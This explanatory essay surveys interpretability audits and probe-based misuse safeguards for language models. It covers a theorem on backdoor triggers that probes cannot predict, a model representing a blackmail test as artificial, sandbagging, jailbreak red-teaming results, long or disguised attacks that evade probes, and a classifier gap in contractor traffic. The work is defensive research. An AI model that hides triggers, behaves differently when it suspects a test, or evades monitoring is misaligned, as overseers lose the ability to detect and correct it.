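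Nanda asks whether an auditor would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the last 0.01% is still 7 million. He suspects that models combine some clean, understandable structure with a long tail of messy special cases, and guesses that important capabilities are in the clean part. That guess is less reassuring for biology, where the dangerous knowledge may be a few rarely used facts.

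A developer who understood 99.9% of a model could, in principle, run only that part and discard the rest, without having to prove anything about what was discarded. This would require an explanation complete enough to replace the model, and nobody has one for a large language model.

Nanda argues that interpretability can still help, because methods based on behaviour are unreliable too, and a second unreliable method is useful if it tends to fail in different cases. If two tests each miss half of all hidden abilities and their failures are independent, only a quarter of those abilities escape both. The second test adds nothing if it misses the same abilities as the first.

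In the auditing game, for example, prompting pointed to Oak but missed Cedar, and the probes did the reverse. Using both tests also produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 30% of harmless models, and the errors are independent, at least one test will flag 51% of them. Adding interpretability to prompting can lower the estimated chance of a hidden ability, but never to zero.

### A theorem about hidden triggers

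In March 2026, a theorem seemed to put a harder limit on probes. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) considers a model that behaves badly only on certain inputs, called triggers. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, and much of cryptography depends on them, but nobody has proved that they do.

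If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom function $F_k$ uses a secret key $k$, and no efficient program that lacks the key can tell its outputs from random ones. Suppose the model's triggers are

$$T_k = \{x : g(x, F_k(x)) = 1\}$$

where $g$ is a simple yes-or-no test that comes out each way about half the time. Haralambiev proves that no efficient algorithm can predict whether a new input is a trigger noticeably better than a coin toss. An algorithm that could would also be able to distinguish $F_k$ from a random function, because on a random function its predictions would be right only half the time. That would contradict the definition of a pseudorandom function.

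The theorem holds for an observer who doesn't have the key. Haralambiev extends it to probes, arguing that a model's activations can be computed efficiently from its input. This step is doubtful, because the model must contain the key in some form to recognize a trigger. Its activations must represent somewhere whether the current input is a trigger, and the theorem doesn't rule out a probe that reads this. Ruling that out would require scrambling the model's computation as well. An earlier result on undetectable backdoors by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which Haralambiev cites, does this under a much stronger cryptographic assumption.

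A probe that can detect the trigger helps only when the trigger is present. An auditor who tests a model on ordinary prompts may never supply it, and the theorem shows that the auditor can't learn which prompts to try by studying the prompts alone.

Haralambiev calls it an open question whether any trained model has triggers this complex. The theorem is also about when a model misbehaves, so it doesn't directly address whether a model knows virology.

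In Haralambiev's experiments, two versions of Mistral 7B learned to reply with hostility to a very simple trigger, questions about losing weight. One version first wrote a justification that presented the hostility as protective. In the middle layers, a probe for harmful intent flagged the version without justifications 96% of the time and the version with them 21%. The probe was noisy, since it also flagged the unmodified model 33% of the time.

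The more likely explanation for the result is that a deception probe relies on some internal sign of deception, and a model that sandbags because of a failed attempt at unlearning may have none. Cryptographic hardness can't explain the result, because anyone could describe that trigger in a sentence.

### What a certificate would be

A true certificate would be a mathematical proof about the model's weights, covering every input in a stated set. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues produced such proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest number from a short list, and proved lower bounds on how often the models were right.

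The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible list. There are about 17 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, which a computer can check. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that.

Gross and colleagues used an explanation of the model's mechanism to shorten the proof. If an explanation shows that a model attends most to the largest number in a list and copies it, a proof can treat many lists as one case and bound the worst error among them. The researchers built 102 proof strategies and compared each proof's length with the accuracy it guaranteed. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that matched the model more faithfully gave tighter guarantees. Because a wrong or incomplete explanation yields a weak bound, the proof also tests the explanation.

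The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is the part of the computation that no explanation covers. The unexplained pieces look like noise and usually cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the case in which they all add up. This allowance grows with each layer. If it doubled every time, it would grow by a factor of about $10^{24}$ over the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, and the guarantee would be worthless.

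Later work has extended the method to other small networks. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that learned an operation from abstract algebra. For 45% of the networks, they used their explanation to prove an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time that checking every input would take.

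Even with better proof methods, a proof would need an exact definition of the behavior it covers. "The largest number in the list" has an exact definition, but "gives dangerous help with biology" does not. A guarantee of average accuracy would also be too weak, because attackers search for the exceptions.

### Where the search for full understanding stands

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly. The team now measures its progress on tasks whose results it can check. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said one influence was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being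 evaluated.

Others disagreed with the shift. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the search for full understanding is still making progress, and cites simpler, more rigorously tested accounts of small parts of networks. It also argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, are a good example of a tool that is useful without being complete. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One receives an activation $h$ and writes a description of it in ordinary language. The other reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation as $\hat{h}$. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction,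 which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A perfect score is 1, and the autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require choosing a concept in advance.

Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it represented the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in Russian. In a separate test, the model did not resort to blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the descriptions suggested that it represented the scenario as artificial. This matters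 to an auditor because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it.

The descriptions also contain false statements, such as quotations that don't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust broad themes over details and give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. They treat the descriptions as hypotheses to check with other methods.

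The tool is much better at finding something than at ruling it out. Between 20% and 40% of the variance remains unexplained, and rare failures barely affect the average score. If a concept appears in one token in a million, always omitting it from the description would lower the score by only about a millionth.

Some researchers have become more hopeful about understanding networks directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Cammarata argued that most individual neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. If this is right, researchers may not need a separate dictionary of features to begin explaining a model. They would still have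 to explain the other neurons, any minor jobs, and how the neurons work together.

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's team announced its own change of priorities in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had mainly aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, and now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only its written reasoning may miss more. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

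## Probes that detect misuse in deployed models

Developers already use linear probes to help block misuse, though Anthropic's interpretability team may not consider its internal monitors ready to be a primary line of defence. These probes are the closest anyone has come in practice to the second half of Amodei's claim, that people who could see inside a model might block every jailbreak.

Detecting misuse with a probe on a deployed model is easier than auditing the model for a hidden ability, because an auditor has to guess which inputs would bring the ability out. The probe reads activations while the model processes the attacker's prompt, so it only has to detect misuse as it happens. To block all jailbreaks, though, it would have to detect misuse in every prompt an attacker could write.

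### A probe as the first filter

Anthropic's original classifier guards checked prompts and answers separately. They added 23% to the cost of running the model, and attackers found requests that each guard classed as harmless because neither read the whole conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper system that Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reads prompts and answers together. The name refers to a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and block, which Anthropic uses to generate training examples.

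At each token $t$, the probe takes the model's activations from every layer, joins them into one long list $\psi_t$, and computes a score $z_t = w \cdot \psi_t + b$. A high score suggests a harmful conversation. Scores for single tokens are noisy, so in training the probe averages the last $M = 16$ of them:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2, the average is about −1.4, and the probe raises no alarm. Only a run of high scores raises the average enough to trigger one. In live use, Anthropic replaces this average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the running average requires storing only one number.

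The training examples have one label for the whole conversation. If two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one turns to weapons, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm during the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's error in proportion to $e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how strongly high scores dominate. Tokens that look harmless then count for very little, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation carries a heavy penalty, which suits a system in which a single flag stops the answer.

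The probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. For a model with $L$ layers and $d$ activations per layer, the probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or $2Ld$ operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues calculate about 377,000 operations per token for Google's Gemma 3 27B, using $L = 46$ and $d = 4096$. Running even the small Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

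When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the conversation to a larger classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. It includes the probe's score because the probe makes different mistakes from the classifier. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe agreed less with an external classifier than two external classifiers agreed with each other, and combining the probe with an external classifier worked better than combining two external classifiers. Nanda hoped for this benefit from adding a second unreliable method.

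### What the red-teaming found

Anthropic compared four systems by paying people to jailbreak them. It counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
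| One classifier reading both sides | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute. The final system uses about a fortieth as much as the single classifier and an eighth as much as the two-classifier version. Its 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic, about 5.5% of which it escalated to the larger classifier. The paper contrasts this rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first guards, but the table shows a much smaller improvement over the older design and slightly more refusals than either intermediate system.

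The red-teaming results are encouraging but too limited to show whether adding the probe made the two-stage design more robust. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours of work, and none that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks. If attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate.

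Red-teamers in the paid programme had also failed to find a jailbreak that got the earlier two-stage system to answer all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

A successful jailbreak may also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions using two attacks like those that had beaten the older safeguards. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference between the two attacks worried them because it suggests attackers could find versions that preserve more of the model's ability.

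### Long texts and disguised requests

Google DeepMind faced a different problem, prompt length, when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested them on very long ones. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In a typical long attack, a harmful request came before or after a large amount of ordinary code.

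A probe that averages its scores over the whole text misses almost all short harmful passages in very long text. If a request contains 100 tokens that each score 5 and 20 that each score −1, the average is 4, which clearly signals misuse. If the same 100 tokens appear among 899,900 that each score −1, the average falls to about −0.999.

One remedy is to use the highest score instead of the average, as a design called MultiMax does. But longer texts are then more likely to cause false alarms, because they offer more chances for a stray high score. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, a harmless text of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of causing at least one.

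The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests combines the two approaches. It takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then uses the highest result:

$$f = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is a learned weight for how much the token matters. The full probe adds up ten such calculations, each with its own weights. The table compares the full probe with simpler probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier. The last column covers attacks that another model rewrote to disguise them.

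| Method | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless texts | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe (learned weights over the whole text) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The new design largely solved the problem with long texts. Training an attention probe directly on long texts worked about as well, but took 22 times as much compute. An automated search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the probe's code, also produced designs similar to MultiMax.

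Disguised attacks remained a serious weakness for the probe, and the language model did much better on them, so Kramár and colleagues combined the two. Their system uses the probe's decision when the probe's score is very low or very high, and sends the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the system had a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that such a pair can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Both results had wide margins of error.

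This work informed Google's deployment of probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from test sets that the researchers built to be difficult, so they don't measure how often the deployed probes fail. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and they cite recent arguments that doing so may be impossible.

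### Why most alarms are false

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate probe raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations with a model are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag about 10,090 conversations, of which only 90, or less than 1%, would be harmful.

A larger classifier can check those 10,090 conversations with about a thousandth of the compute needed to check all 10 million. If it confirmed 90% of the correct flags and cleared 99% of the false ones, 81 correct flags and 100 false ones would remain. About 45% of the final flags would be correct, but the system would miss 19 harmful conversations instead of 10.

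A developer can catch some of those missed conversations by lowering the probe's threshold, since escalation only sends a conversation to the larger classifier and doesn't refuse it. If the probe escalated 5.5% of the 10 million conversations, as Anthropic's did in its test, the larger classifier would process 550,000. A final refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals. Even if these included all 100 harmful conversations, 98% of the refusals would be of harmless ones.

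In biology, many false alarms occur because vaccine researchers use much of the same vocabulary as someone trying to build a weapon, and a few alarming words can raise a probe's score. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) argues that adding harmless scientific text to the training data hasn't fixed this, because the usual training methods still reward a probe for relying on its few highest scores.

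Their probe, published in April 2026, averages the eight highest-scoring windows of text during training, so one suspicious phrase isn't enough for a high score. A penalty also discourages isolated spikes in the score, but only in harmless conversations. Applying it to harmful conversations, where the evidence may be scattered, made detection worse.

One of their measures was the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one. A strong earlier probe scored 97.4%, and the new method cut the remaining error by 31%, raising the score to about 98.2%. They also report that it caught considerably more harmful conversations at a 1% false alarm rate. In the example above, that rate would still produce about 100,000 false alarms, so this probe too would need a larger classifier to check the conversations it flags.

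Another of their results supports Amodei's idea more directly. Even after models were fine-tuned to converse in ciphers, probes built for the original models still detected harmful intent, with ranking accuracy as high as 98.85%. Someone reading the text would see gibberish, but the activations still carried the meaning. However, Kramár and colleagues' probe missed over 40% of disguised cyberattacks, so a probe that works against one kind of disguise may not work against others.

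### Guarding a model that has the knowledge

In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections. By August 2026, it was more definite about Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) states that the model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the person couldn't find elsewhere. Anthropic also judged that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

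The safeguards therefore don't depend on the model lacking dangerous knowledge. When a classifier flags a restricted biology request or a harmful answer, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. After a false alarm, the user usually gets a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked in this way, because the alternative was delaying the whole model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model, Opus 5, by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday health and educational questions. Opus 5 still handles requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, along with some borderline requests that are very probably harmless. Fable 5 is therefore unsuitable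 for professional biology research, and Anthropic plans to give vetted researchers separate access.

With a model like this, safety depends on whether anyone can get past the classifiers, and Anthropic still tests that by attacking them. In October 2026, an update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported on an automated red-teaming system that attacked three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The company compared the system's results with those from its paid programme for human red-teamers, using the same eight questions. In 24 comparisons, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human programme had run for weeks to months.

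This helps a defender who can find and fix weaknesses before anyone else does. It also suggests that an attacker with similar tools wouldn't need many skilled people. The comparison doesn't show how many jailbreaks remain, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers. More than a year after Amodei's essay, developers search for jailbreaks much faster, but they still can't tell from a model's internals which ones exist.

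### Traffic the classifiers never checked

A classifier can also fail because nobody has connected it. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding software could act as effective jailbreaks, no matter how good the classifier was. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed a much larger failure of this kind.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of suspicious conversations for review, so the usual checks couldn't reveal the gap. Outside vendors had vetted the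 contractors, but many of their checks were too weak to stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message the contractors had sent. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reasonable evidence that nothing terrible happened, though a model searching old transcripts can miss a disguised request, as a live classifier can.

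The Next Web also describes another breach on the same platforms, in which a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. These included Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. For about two weeks, the contractors could use it without any classifier to block dangerous biology.

The blogger thezvi (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the eleven-month gap had increased real-world risk. But it concluded that similar undiscovered problems were now more likely, and it raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low".
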